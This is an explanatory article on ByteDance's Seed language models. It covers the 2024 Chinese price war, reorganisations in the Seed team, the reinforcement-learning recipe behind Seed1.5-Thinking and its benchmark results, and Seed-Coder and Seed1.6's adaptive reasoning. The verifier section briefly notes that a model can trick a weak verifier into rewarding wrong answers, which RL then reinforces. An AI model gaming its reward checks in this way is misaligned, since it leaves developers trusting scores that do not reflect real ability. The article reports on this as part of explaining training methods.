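# ByteDance's Seed language models: Seed1.5-Thinking, Seed1.6, Seed-Coder and Seed-OSS

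## The Seed team and its low prices, 2023 to early 2025

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, founded its Seed research team in 2023 to build AI models. Seed's language models run ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, and other businesses can pay to use them through the company's cloud division, Volcano Engine. In 2025 the team released Seed1.5-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers; Seed-Coder, a family of small models for programming; Seed1.6, a general-purpose model; and Seed-OSS, which anyone can download and run.

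ByteDance Seed's profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Bytedance-Seed* (2025), lists speech, vision and computing infrastructure among the team's fields, as well as language. It also mentions laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States, and more than 50 applications that use the models.

A model often has two names, because researchers use the team's name, Seed, and customers see the chatbot's, Doubao. Volcano Engine sells Seed1.6 as doubao-seed-1-6. Newspapers sometimes drop "Seed". The Standard's *ByteDance AI models latest edition undercuts DeepSeek pricing by over 60pc*, for example, gives the starting price of "Doubao 1.6" as 2.6 yuan per million tokens. The 2024 models had only the commercial name. Doubao was previously called Yunque, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena with Doubao, Offering Ultra-Low Cost and Versatile Applications* (2024).

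### Terms and tests

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word, and customers pay by the token. A thousand tokens come to about 750 English words. Published conversions for Chinese differ. 王 and 王 (2024), in *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析*, an analysis of the Chinese price war from the think tank CCID, equate a million tokens with about 500,000 characters, or 500 per thousand. Pandaily's *ByteDance Released DouBao Large Model* equates a thousand Doubao tokens with more than 1,500 characters, three times as many. Models divide text differently, so the same page can cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token.

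Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, describes a model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about 5.5%, for each token. The computation per token depends mostly on these active parameters. The operator must still keep the whole model in memory, which is one reason MoE models are most worthwhile under heavy traffic.

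Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Many then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL is the main way to build reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. VentureBeat's *Now it's TikTok parent ByteDance's turn for a reasoning AI* traces the trend to OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The working also consists of tokens, so it adds to the cost of an answer.

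An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, though its developer may keep everything else private. The European Open Source AI Index found a permissive licence for Seed-OSS but no training code or account of where the data came from.

Seed and its competitors regularly report scores on three tests. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-problem contest for strong high-school students, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard for non-specialists even with a web search. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one when its change to the code passes the project's tests.

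### The price cut of May 2024

ByteDance was late to sell its models to businesses. It began on 15 May 2024, when Tan Dai, president of Volcano Engine, presented a family of models ranging from the top-end Doubao Pro to the cheaper Doubao Lite, with special versions for recognising audio and creating virtual characters. The price drew more attention than the models' abilities. Doubao Pro cost 0.0008 yuan per thousand input tokens, or 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million. TechNode's *ByteDance surprises AI rivals with ultra low cost Doubao model* (2024) noted that OpenAI launched GPT-4o that week at $5 per million input tokens, roughly 45 times as much.

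ByteDance advertised the price as 99.3% below the industry average. That is correct if the average was 0.12 yuan per thousand tokens, the figure Pandaily gives for models of the same specification. According to tech360.tv, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen charged that much. But Doubao Pro was only 20% cheaper than DeepSeek's V2 model, which had been released nine days earlier at 0.001 yuan per thousand tokens.

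KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* treats DeepSeek V2 as the start of the price war, and the dates support this. The prices below are from that article, in yuan per million tokens.

| May 2024 | Company and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek V2 | new model | 1 |
| 11 May | Zhipu AI, GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | new model | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Cloud, Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
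| 21 May | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | paid | free |
| 21 May | 01.AI, Yi-Large | 20 | 20 |

Baidu followed Alibaba four hours later. Tencent also cut its prices, which Caixin Global's *Chinese tech giants bet big on AI to boost cloud business* (2024) describes as a response to ByteDance's discount. The speech-technology company iFlytek made its smallest model free, while the start-up 01.AI refused to join the price cuts.

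The discounts were narrower than the headlines suggested. 王 and 王 point out that the free models were mostly lightweight ones, and that Zhipu kept its stronger GLM-4 at the equivalent of 100 yuan per million tokens. The companies also did not lower their prices for customising a model or running a private copy. ByteDance's offer stood out because the low price applied to a main model. ByteDance continued its discounts in December, when Tan set a price of 3 yuan per million tokens for a new Doubao model that could interpret images. The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024) reported this as an 85% reduction.

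### Efficiency or subsidy

At the launch, Tan, the president of Volcano Engine, attributed the low prices to the model's structure and to "hybrid scheduling" of cloud computing power, which presumably means shifting machines between jobs so that fewer stand idle. He also said heavy use would lower the cost of each answer further. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a server that handles many requests together spreads the cost of holding the model in memory, and ByteDance can keep its servers busy with its own apps.

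Daily traffic to the Doubao models grew 33-fold between May and the end of 2024, from 120 billion tokens to more than 4 trillion, according to Xiao in *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing*. Xiao's unnamed sources also said that the models still earned a positive gross margin after the price cuts, meaning that revenue from the models exceeded the cost of serving them.

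DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the story differently in a July 2024 interview, translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk in *Deepseek*. He said that DeepSeek set its price slightly above cost, and that ByteDance was the first to match it with a flagship model. The large companies had much higher costs, Liang said, and "we never expected anyone would do this at a loss". Liang was a competitor with no access to ByteDance's accounts, but the accusation fitted how Chinese internet companies had behaved before. 王 and 王 compare the price war to the subsidy battles among ride-hailing and food-delivery apps. They argue that the big technology companies could use income from their cloud businesses to support cheap models, and would gain users and data for improving the models in return.

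王 and 王 do not choose between the two explanations. They list falling costs as a precondition of the price cuts and mention MoE as one technique Volcano Engine could use to lower its costs. DeepSeek's price is evidence for ByteDance's side. If a start-up could sell tokens at 1 yuan per million and make a small profit, then 0.8 yuan was not absurd for a company with more customers and an efficient model.

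It is harder to establish whether ByteDance had such a model in May 2024. The most specific figure is the 50% gross margin that Xiao's sources gave for Doubao-1.5-pro, the January 2025 model, which sold at the same input price as its predecessor. Assuming a similar mix of use, the original Doubao Pro would have lost money on each sale only if it cost more than twice as much to serve. That is quite possible, since the architecture changed and traffic rose 33-fold between the two models. The 50% figure makes a lasting subsidy unlikely, but it doesn't show whether ByteDance sold at a loss in the first months.

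Gross margin also excludes research and training. Xiao reports that ByteDance's model business as a whole was still unprofitable in January 2025 because of heavy spending on research and development. The company could therefore profit on each token while its model business lost money, so both camps could cite the same accounts.

Tan, Volcano Engine's president, later gave another reason for the low prices. Cheng's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices* reports a 2026 interview in which Tan said the company had always wanted "scale with gross margin" and that prices fell in 2024 because "models were only worth that much at the time". This explanation is about what customers would pay, while the launch speech was about costs. It seems the more candid of the two, since several companies were then selling models of similar quality and none could easily charge more.

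### Doubao-1.5-pro and the shock of DeepSeek R1

ByteDance released Doubao-1.5-pro, an MoE model, on 22 January 2025, without open weights. Its main technical claim was that the model performed as well as a dense model with seven times as many active parameters, compared with the industry's usual ratio of about three. At a ratio of seven, an MoE model with 20 billion active parameters would match a dense model of 140 billion. The comparison favors MoE models because it leaves out inactive parameters, which still occupy memory, but it reflects the computation needed for each token and therefore much of the price.

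Volcano Engine charged 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Input that the system had recently processed and stored, such as long instructions repeated with every request, cost 0.16 yuan per million tokens. The smaller Doubao-1.5-lite cost 0.3 yuan for input and 0.6 yuan for output.

Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Doubao-1.5-pro Model with 50% Gross Margin* reported that the model beat GPT-4o in several categories of test. ByteDance also claimed a better AIME result than o1, according to Fast Company Middle East. The company said it trained the model without data generated by other models, according to datayuan's *Doubao large model 1.5Pro is officially released*. That would rule out distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

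Two days earlier DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that it said rivalled o1, with weights that anyone could download. R1 drew more attention than Doubao, despite ByteDance's low token prices and large marketing operation. ByteDance had spent 2024 turning Doubao into China's most popular AI app, but DeepSeek passed it in daily active users in late January, according to QuestMobile figures in South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*.

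ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told employees at a company-wide meeting on 13 February that the leading AI start-ups had begun work between 2018 and 2021. ByteDance, he said, did not discuss models such as GPT in its half-yearly technical review until 2023, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*. Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* quotes an insider who called the development of the language model "merely average" and considered the voice model the team's real success. The same article lists a new goal for 2025, which was to push the limits of intelligence rather than chase product figures such as Doubao's daily users.

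### Wu Yonghui and Seed Edge

The team's first head was Zhu Wenjia, a former chief of research and development at TikTok who set up ByteDance's first large-language-model group in 2023. In February 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, most recently as a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* describes Wu as one of the key researchers behind Google's Gemini models. Lv's *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui* repeats an unconfirmed starting date of 17 February.

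Press accounts differ on whether Wu replaced Zhu. Pandaily called Wu the new head of Seed in its headline. ByteDance told reporters that Wu would concentrate on basic research and Zhu on applying the models, with both reporting to Liang Rubo. The South China Morning Post found that several leaders who had reported to Zhu now reported to Wu, including Xiang Liang, who had led work on the Doubao language model. This suggests that Wu had the larger share of model development. Zhu stayed through several later reorganisations and was still speaking for Seed's management in December 2026.

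Seed Edge, a programme for long-term research, came slightly before Wu. ByteDance announced it on 23 January 2025, three days after R1. The timing invites the idea that DeepSeek provoked it, but a programme with its own computing budget probably took longer than three days to arrange, and the announcement, ByteDance Seed's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025), cites o1 and never mentions DeepSeek. It sets out five directions:

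- reasoning, including RL with as much computing power as the initial training of a model;
- perception, including models that learn from raw real-world data as well as language;
- model designs that suit the next generation of chips;
- new ways of learning, with possible replacements for next-token prediction;
- the next way to make models more capable by increasing their scale.

The programme is best known for having no performance reviews. In its January announcement, ByteDance promised only a "long-term evaluation method". The programme's later web page, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Edge*, describes longer evaluation cycles with no half-yearly reviews and no OKRs, the "objectives and key results" that many technology companies use to set and check employees' goals. In a December 2026 talk, summarised by 邓 and 张 (2026) in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, Zhu said that ByteDance had abolished performance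 appraisal in the unit to protect long-term work. One product of that freedom was Ouro, an open model from October 2025 that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters.

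## Seed1.5-Thinking and its reinforcement learning, April 2025

On 10 April 2025, less than three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Seed team presented its own reasoning model, Seed1.5-Thinking. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, less than a third as many as R1, and uses 20 billion of them for each token. Seed kept the weights private but described the training at length in a technical report, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), and in several papers on reinforcement learning published that spring.

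The model first learned to imitate 400,000 example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and was then trained with RL on problems it had to solve itself.

### The training data

About 300,000 of the fine-tuning examples had checkable answers, and the other 100,000 covered subjects such as creative writing, general knowledge and safety. Seed needed examples with long chains of thought, which people rarely write down. Its experts worked with an internal model to get a few dozen good ones, trained a first reasoning model on them, and used that model to produce many more. They then kept only the answers that an automatic checker accepted, a technique called rejection sampling.

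For RL, Seed used four kinds of material:

- about 100,000 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, mostly mathematics;
- programming-contest problems with unit tests, which run the model's code and check its output;
- about 10,000 puzzles of 22 types, such as Sudoku and mazes, from programs that also check the answers and can adjust the difficulty;
- prompts without checkable answers, such as translation and role-play, from the training of Doubao-1.5-pro.

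Seed started with several hundred thousand science and mathematics problems. To remove the easy ones, it had Doubao-1.5-pro attempt each problem several times and dropped the problem if every attempt was correct. To find wrong answer keys, Seed gave the problems to strong reasoning models and looked for cases where the models' answers contradicted the key and either agreed with one another or took very little reasoning. Human experts then checked those keys.

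Seed also rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model could not guess, and changed many mathematics problems to have whole-number answers. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a related set of 17,000 problems. The original answer was 11 − 2√6. In the new version, the model is given the form k − m√n and must find k + m + n, which is 19.

From the prompts without checkable answers, Seed removed those whose sample answers all scored about the same. It also removed those on which Doubao-1.5-pro had already improved a lot, because further training on them narrowed the range of answers the model would try.

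### Verifiers and the pairwise reward model

A simple program may reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer. Seed therefore used language models as verifiers. The basic Seed-Verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs yes or no according to human-written principles. Seed-Thinking-Verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Seed trained it on verification alongside mathematics problems, checking its verdicts just as it checked the mathematics answers.

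The reasoning verifier is harder to trick into rewarding a wrong answer than the basic one, Seed-Verifier. It is also more consistent when two correct answers have different forms, such as 2¹⁹ and 524,288, and it handles unusual cases better. On 456 human-labelled cases, which Seed chose because the basic verifier gave unstable verdicts on them, the reasoning verifier was right 99.3% of the time, against 82.7% for the basic one. On the training data, they scored above 99% and above 98% respectively, so the usual difference is about one point. Even that can matter, because RL also reinforces wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The reasoning verifier needs much more computing.

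For tasks without a verifiable answer, such as writing a poem, Seed used a reward model that compares two answers. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo et al., 2025) describes the method. A conventional reward model scores each answer separately on an open-ended scale, and the same score can mean different things for different prompts. The pairwise model's reward is the probability it assigns to a new answer being better than a reference answer. Language models tend to favour an answer for its position, so the system compares the two in both orders and averages the results, which gives identical answers a score of exactly 0.5.

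Xu and colleagues trained this model on 261,760 human comparisons. Its rewards always lie between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to combine with a verifier's results. Seed found that mixed training became more stable.

### Why RL on long reasoning is unstable

Seed's RL runs on reasoning models often crashed, and two runs could end as much as 10 points apart. Much of the trouble came from the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to predict at every token how much reward the answer will finally earn. The change in that prediction from one token to the next, plus any reward received, is δ. Each token's "advantage", which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, adds up the changes that follow:

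Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the final reward minus the prediction at that token. A lower λ makes the signal less noisy but more dependent on the value model.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) that a model trained with plain PPO reached only 5.6% on AIME and that its answers became shorter. They traced the collapse to the value model, which developers usually start from a reward model. The reward model has learned to score only finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones, so the value model's predictions rise as an answer goes on, whatever the answer contains. This inflates the advantage of early tokens and pushes the language model towards answers too short for reasoning.

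**Value pretraining** corrects the value model's starting point before RL begins. A fixed version of the language model writes many answers, and the value model trains on their actual rewards until its predictions are accurate.

With **decoupled advantage estimation**, Seed trained the value model with λ = 1 and the model that writes the answers with a lower λ. At the usual setting of λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away keeps only 0.6% of its weight, so the value model learns almost nothing from it about the early parts of a long answer. The two changes together raised the AIME score to 49.0%.

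**Length-adaptive estimation**, introduced next in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the length of the answer in tokens and α is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. An answer of 400 tokens gets the traditional λ of 0.95. For 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998, so a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps about 13.5% of its weight, compared with practically none at λ = 0.95.

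VAPO also uses several fixes from DAPO, which Seed had developed with Tsinghua University. DAPO has no value model. Instead, like DeepSeek's GRPO, it samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

**Dynamic sampling** removes questions that give no training signal. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, no answer scores above or below the average, so every advantage is zero. DAPO discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

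**Clip-higher** changes PPO's limit on how far one update may move a token's probability. If r is the new probability divided by the old one, PPO maximises

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A)

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds. Both values of ε are normally 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 can then rise to certainty, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Rare tokens that might begin a new line of reasoning hardly spread, and the model's answers soon become nearly identical. DAPO raises ε_high to 0.28 and leaves ε_low at 0.2, because a looser lower bound could eliminate rare tokens altogether. The new limit for the rare token, 0.0128, seems a tiny change, but it compounds. After ten rounds at the limit, the token's probability would be about 12% instead of 6%.

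**Token-level loss** gives every token the same weight. GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. GRPO therefore barely penalizes long stretches of repetition or gibberish.

VAPO's **extra loss on correct examples** trains the model to imitate its own correct answers directly, so it learns more from them when they are rare. Seed1.5-Thinking used all seven remedies. Seed also adjusted the mix of prompts during the run so that improving in one field would not make the model worse in another.

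### How much the remedies contributed

Seed tested both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight dense model from Alibaba. On AIME 2024, DAPO scored 50% and VAPO 60%, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's own RL on the same model. Yue and colleagues then removed one part of VAPO at a time.

| Version of VAPO | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 60% |
| Without repeated sampling of each question | 55% |
| Without the extra loss on correct examples | 54% |
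| Without token-level loss | 53% |
| Without clip-higher | 46% |
| Without length-adaptive estimation | 45% |
| Without decoupled estimation | 33% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Plain PPO | 5% |

The seven losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 points between plain PPO and the complete method, so the remedies depend on one another. Removing clip-higher lowered VAPO's score by 14 points, but adding it gained only 2 points when Yu and colleagues built DAPO step by step from GRPO's 30%. Dynamic sampling, which they added last, gained 8.

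VAPO also beat DAPO on a 150-billion-parameter Seed model, 79% to 73%, in runs with a limited number of steps. Seed concluded that researchers can compare algorithms on Qwen-32B before training a larger model. This would save a lot of money, but results from two algorithms on two models are weak evidence for that conclusion.

Another experiment started RL from a model fine-tuned with rejection sampling. The model stopped improving sooner and finished at 54% on AIME, compared with 58% without this step. Perhaps the filtered answers had already narrowed its range of approaches. The result is hard to reconcile with Seed's own recipe, in which rejection sampling supplied much of the fine-tuning data.

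### The streaming rollout system

Answers in a batch vary greatly in length, and processors that finish early stand idle until the longest answer is done. Seed's streaming rollout system moves unfinished answers to separate machines, which continue them while training goes on. One setting fixes the share of answers that must come entirely from the latest version of the model, and the rest can include text from older versions. Seed reports that this made each cycle three times as fast, though the model learns from some slightly outdated answers. The system runs on HybridFlow, a framework that ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong released as open source under the name veRL. One central program directs the sequence of steps, while groups of workers do the heavy computation for each model, so a researcher can change the algorithm without rewriting the distributed code. Sheng, Wu and colleagues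 (2024), in *HybridFlow*, measured throughput 1.53 to 20.57 times that of earlier systems.

### Results in April 2025

AIME has only 30 problems a year across its two papers, so each is worth more than three percentage points of a model's score. To separate the best models more reliably, Seed worked with mathematicians on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. They reworked the structure and setting of competition questions so that a model could not rely on having seen the originals. Every answer is a whole number of any size that does not appear in the question.

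The table gives Seed's figures for its own model and three competitors, in per cent.

| Test | Seed1.5-Thinking | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 48.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| GPQA | 77.3 | 71.5 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
| Codeforces, average attempt | 36.3 | 32.0 | 50.9 | 40.3 |
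| Codeforces, best of eight | 55.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 56.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 63.8 |
| ARC-AGI | 39.9 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 12.9 | 30.1 | 13.8 | 52.9 |

Seed1.5-Thinking beat R1 on most of these tests with far fewer parameters, but the claim that it matched o3-mini in mathematics is based on AIME 2024. Its score was almost 13 points lower on the 2025 problems, while o3-mini's was less than one point lower. The 2024 problems had been public for over a year, and Seed had used them to develop DAPO and VAPO, so AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME are better measures of mathematical ability. Seed1.5-Thinking was more than 10 points behind o3-mini and Gemini on both.

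Seed1.5-Thinking did best on ARC-AGI, in which a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Seed attributes a significant part of the improvement to its logic puzzles. The model did worst on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Seed argues that SimpleQA mainly measures memory, which depends on the size of the underlying model. This is plausible, since R1 is much larger and o3-mini also did badly, but R1 was still the better choice for looking up facts.

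Seed1.5-Thinking solved 55.0% of the problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests in at least one of eight attempts. Individual attempts succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. Seed chose the higher figure as its headline programming result because contestants can also submit more than once.

For everyday tasks, specialists compared the model with R1 in multi-turn conversations, marking each conversation as a win or a loss and scoring every turn from 0 to 4. Seed reports a "win ratio" of 8.0%, which is most likely the margin between wins and losses, or about 54 wins to 46 losses per hundred conversations. Elsewhere Seed describes the figure as an 8% lead in win rate. It cannot be the share of conversations won, since the model would then have lost 92% of them.

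### What later researchers kept, corrected and disputed

Of Seed1.5-Thinking's training techniques, clip-higher has lasted best. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) included it in its starting recipe because it was already widely used. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) kept the exact clipping values of 0.2 and 0.28 and used BeyondAIME as one of its tests. That paper came partly from Seed but used GRPO, which has no value model, so even Seed's researchers did not always choose to use one.

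*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that token-level loss helped base models, which have only been pretrained, but did little for models already trained to follow instructions. Seed measured its 7-point gain on a base model, but Seed1.5-Thinking had already been fine-tuned, so it may have gained less.

Khatri and colleagues found a more serious limitation in DAPO in RL experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. With enough compute, models trained with DAPO's loss function levelled off at a lower score than those trained with two newer ones, GSPO and CISPO. When a token reaches the limit in DAPO's formula, the model stops learning from it in that update. CISPO caps the token's weight, but the model still learns from it.

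The main dispute is whether VAPO's value model can assign credit to individual steps, as Yue and colleagues had argued. DAPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the value model by restarting answers many times from intermediate points and counting how often they succeeded. The true chance of success often rose or fell sharply from one step to the next, while the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat. *TPPO* (2026) includes cases in which the prediction rose as the chance of success fell.

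Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training with λ = 1, the setting that Seed recommends for the value model. Every token in an answer then has the same target, the final reward. The average squared error equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions within the answer, so training on each answer pushes its predictions towards a single value. Unlimited data would overcome this, because answers that share a beginning can end differently, but real training has few such answers. When the researchers trained the value model on only three well-separated positions per answer, its error 30% of the way through an answer fell by 36%. Their experiments used standard PPO on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, not the complete VAPO recipe.

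Value pretraining has had mixed results. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found no benefit from warming up the value model in a small test with 1,460 problems that the starting model could already solve. *EasyPPO* (2026) begins updating the main model only after a warm-up. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept the step but changed the training data. Seed had trained the value model on answers from the initial model. In the *S3AC* experiments, only 5.0% of such answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, so the value model saw few examples of successful long reasoning. Adding answers from stronger versions of the model improved the value model's early predictions and the final results.

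Shen and colleagues also kept the formula for λ but raised α from Seed's 0.05 to 1.5. At 0.05, the final reward has a direct weight of about two billionths at the first token of a long answer, so the opening steps depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions. At 1.5, the weight is about one half, so these steps depend less on those predictions, which Li and colleagues found unreliable.

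Their method outperformed an updated version of GRPO on models from 1.5 billion to 397 billion parameters. For the largest model, the average score on five tests rose from 85.1% to 87.3%. GRPO already compares answers to the same question, so this gain suggests that a value model can still add useful information. However, each training step took 27 to 40% longer.

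## Seed-Coder and Seed1.6, May to July 2025

In May 2025, a month after presenting Seed1.5-Thinking, the Seed team released Seed-Coder, a family of three open-weight programming models with about 8 billion parameters each. The base model completes code, the instruct model follows requests, and the reasoning model writes a chain of thought before answering. In June, ByteDance released Seed1.6, a much larger commercial model that can automatically turn its reasoning on or off.

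### Seed-Coder

Much of the technical report, *Seed-Coder* (2025), concerns the choice of training data. Developers of earlier code models relied heavily on hand-written rules, and one open model, OpenCoder, used more than 130. Rules can catch a file without comments but often miss bad logic. Seed's example is a neatly documented function that prints "Freezing" only when the temperature is both below 0 and above 1. Seed therefore gave most of the filtering of its GitHub code to language models:

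1. Seed removed duplicates, near-duplicates and files with syntax errors, which cut the raw data by about 98%.
2. DeepSeek-V2-Chat scored 222,066 of the files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability.
3. A model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to predict those scores, since it was cheap enough to run on everything.
4. Seed dropped the lowest-scoring tenth and kept about 1 trillion tokens in 89 programming languages.

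The report's subtitle, "Let the Code Model Curate Data for Itself", is slightly inaccurate, because the scores came from a competitor's model. Seed added web pages about code and records of developers' changes, and trained the base model on 6 trillion tokens in all.

On SWE-bench Verified, the instruct model solved 19.2% of the issues when it followed a fixed workflow. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solved 14.6%, and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-14B 19.4%. After some distillation from DeepSeek R1, RL raised the reasoning model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, from 39.0% to 53.6%, still behind Qwen3-8B's 57.4% with reasoning switched on.

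Seed left general web text out of Seed-Coder's training data, so the models have limited general knowledge. Seed also considers the mathematical data insufficient. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, six times as many as Seed-Coder.

### Two versions of Seed1.6

Volcano Engine launched Seed1.6 on 11 June 2025. Yicai Global (2025) listed three models: Seed1.6, Seed1.6-Thinking and Seed1.6-flash. The flash model gives quick replies for uses such as customer service and voice assistants.

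ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* (2025) describes an MoE model with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Its initial training had three stages. The first used only text, including web pages, books, papers and code. The second added images and raised the share of academic, code and reasoning data. The third used progressively longer documents to extend the context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once, from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens (roughly 190,000 English words).

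Seed made two models from this base, which differ in how they reason. Seed1.6-Thinking always writes a chain of thought. Seed trained it the same way as Seed1.5-Thinking, but with more computing power, more data and added images. Seed also tried parallel decoding, which lets the model use more thinking tokens before it answers, without further training. This raised its BeyondAIME score by 8 points.

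The model sold simply as Seed1.6 has three modes, which users select through the prompt:

- **FullCoT** reasons before every answer. Seed says its results are comparable to those of Seed1.6-Thinking, with shorter chains of thought.
- **NoCoT** always answers directly.
- **AdaCoT** chooses between reasoning and a direct answer for each query.

### How AdaCoT works

The training method is also called AdaCoT. Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AdaCoT* on an earlier Seed model with 150 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. A reasoning model wastes tokens when it works through "What is 1+1?" at length, and most earlier remedies shortened the reasoning without determining whether the query needed any.

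The researchers first had a language model label training queries by whether they needed thinking, following written principles. Queries that called for several steps of analysis needed it, while those that called for simple recall did not. About 67% of the fine-tuning examples were labeled as needing thinking, and their answers kept the full chain of thought. The other answers had an empty reasoning section. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model both formats and began to teach it when to use each.

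RL then adjusted the choice. The reward for an answer was

R = R_base − α₁·P_miss − α₂·P_over − γ·P_fmt

R_base measures the quality of the answer. Each P is either 0 or 1. P_miss is 1 if the model skipped reasoning that the query needed, P_over is 1 if it reasoned when the query didn't need it, and P_fmt is 1 if it broke the required format. The coefficients set the size of each penalty. Lou and colleagues used α₁ = 0.2, α₂ = 0.3 and γ = 1 in the version they chose for their traffic test.

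Suppose a user asks for the world's tallest mountain, a query labelled as easy. A direct answer might score 0.8 for quality, while an answer after long reasoning might score 0.9 because it adds a useful detail. The penalty for needless reasoning reduces the second reward to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so training favours the direct answer. Reasoning would have to raise the quality score by more than 0.3 for training to favour it.

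The researchers ran RL on mathematics before general queries, which created a problem. Reasoning helps with almost every hard mathematics question, so the mathematics stage kept rewarding the model for choosing to think, and the model began to think about everything.

The test used 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of which needed reasoning. After the mathematics stage, the model reasoned on nearly all of them and chose correctly whether to reason only 50.6% of the time.

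The remedy, used during the mathematics stage, was to leave one token out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model always writes a marker that opens the reasoning section, and the next token either closes the section or begins a chain of thought. Lou and colleagues excluded that next token, so the model could still learn to reason better, but the mathematics problems no longer directly taught it to reason more often. Its accuracy on the everyday prompts was 81.3%, slightly above the 79.5% before RL.

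These figures measure agreement with human-checked labels based on the same principles as the training labels. They do not directly measure whether reasoning would have improved each answer.

Another variant wrote a short assessment of each query's difficulty before choosing. It reached 85.8% after fine-tuning alone, but the researchers dropped it because the assessment would have added tokens to every query, even easy ones.

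### The trade-off between quality and cost

Lou and colleagues trained four adaptive versions with different penalties and compared them on 15 benchmarks with models that always or never reasoned. The table gives the triggering rate, the share of queries on which each model wrote a chain of thought.

| Model | α₁ (missed reasoning) | α₂ (needless reasoning) | Triggering rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
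| Never reasons | – | – | 0% | 47.7% |
| Adaptive, version 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1% | 59.7% |
| Adaptive, version 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 53.3% | 62.8% |
| Adaptive, version 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.4% | 64.3% |
| Adaptive, version 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| Always reasons | – | – | 100% | 65.0% |

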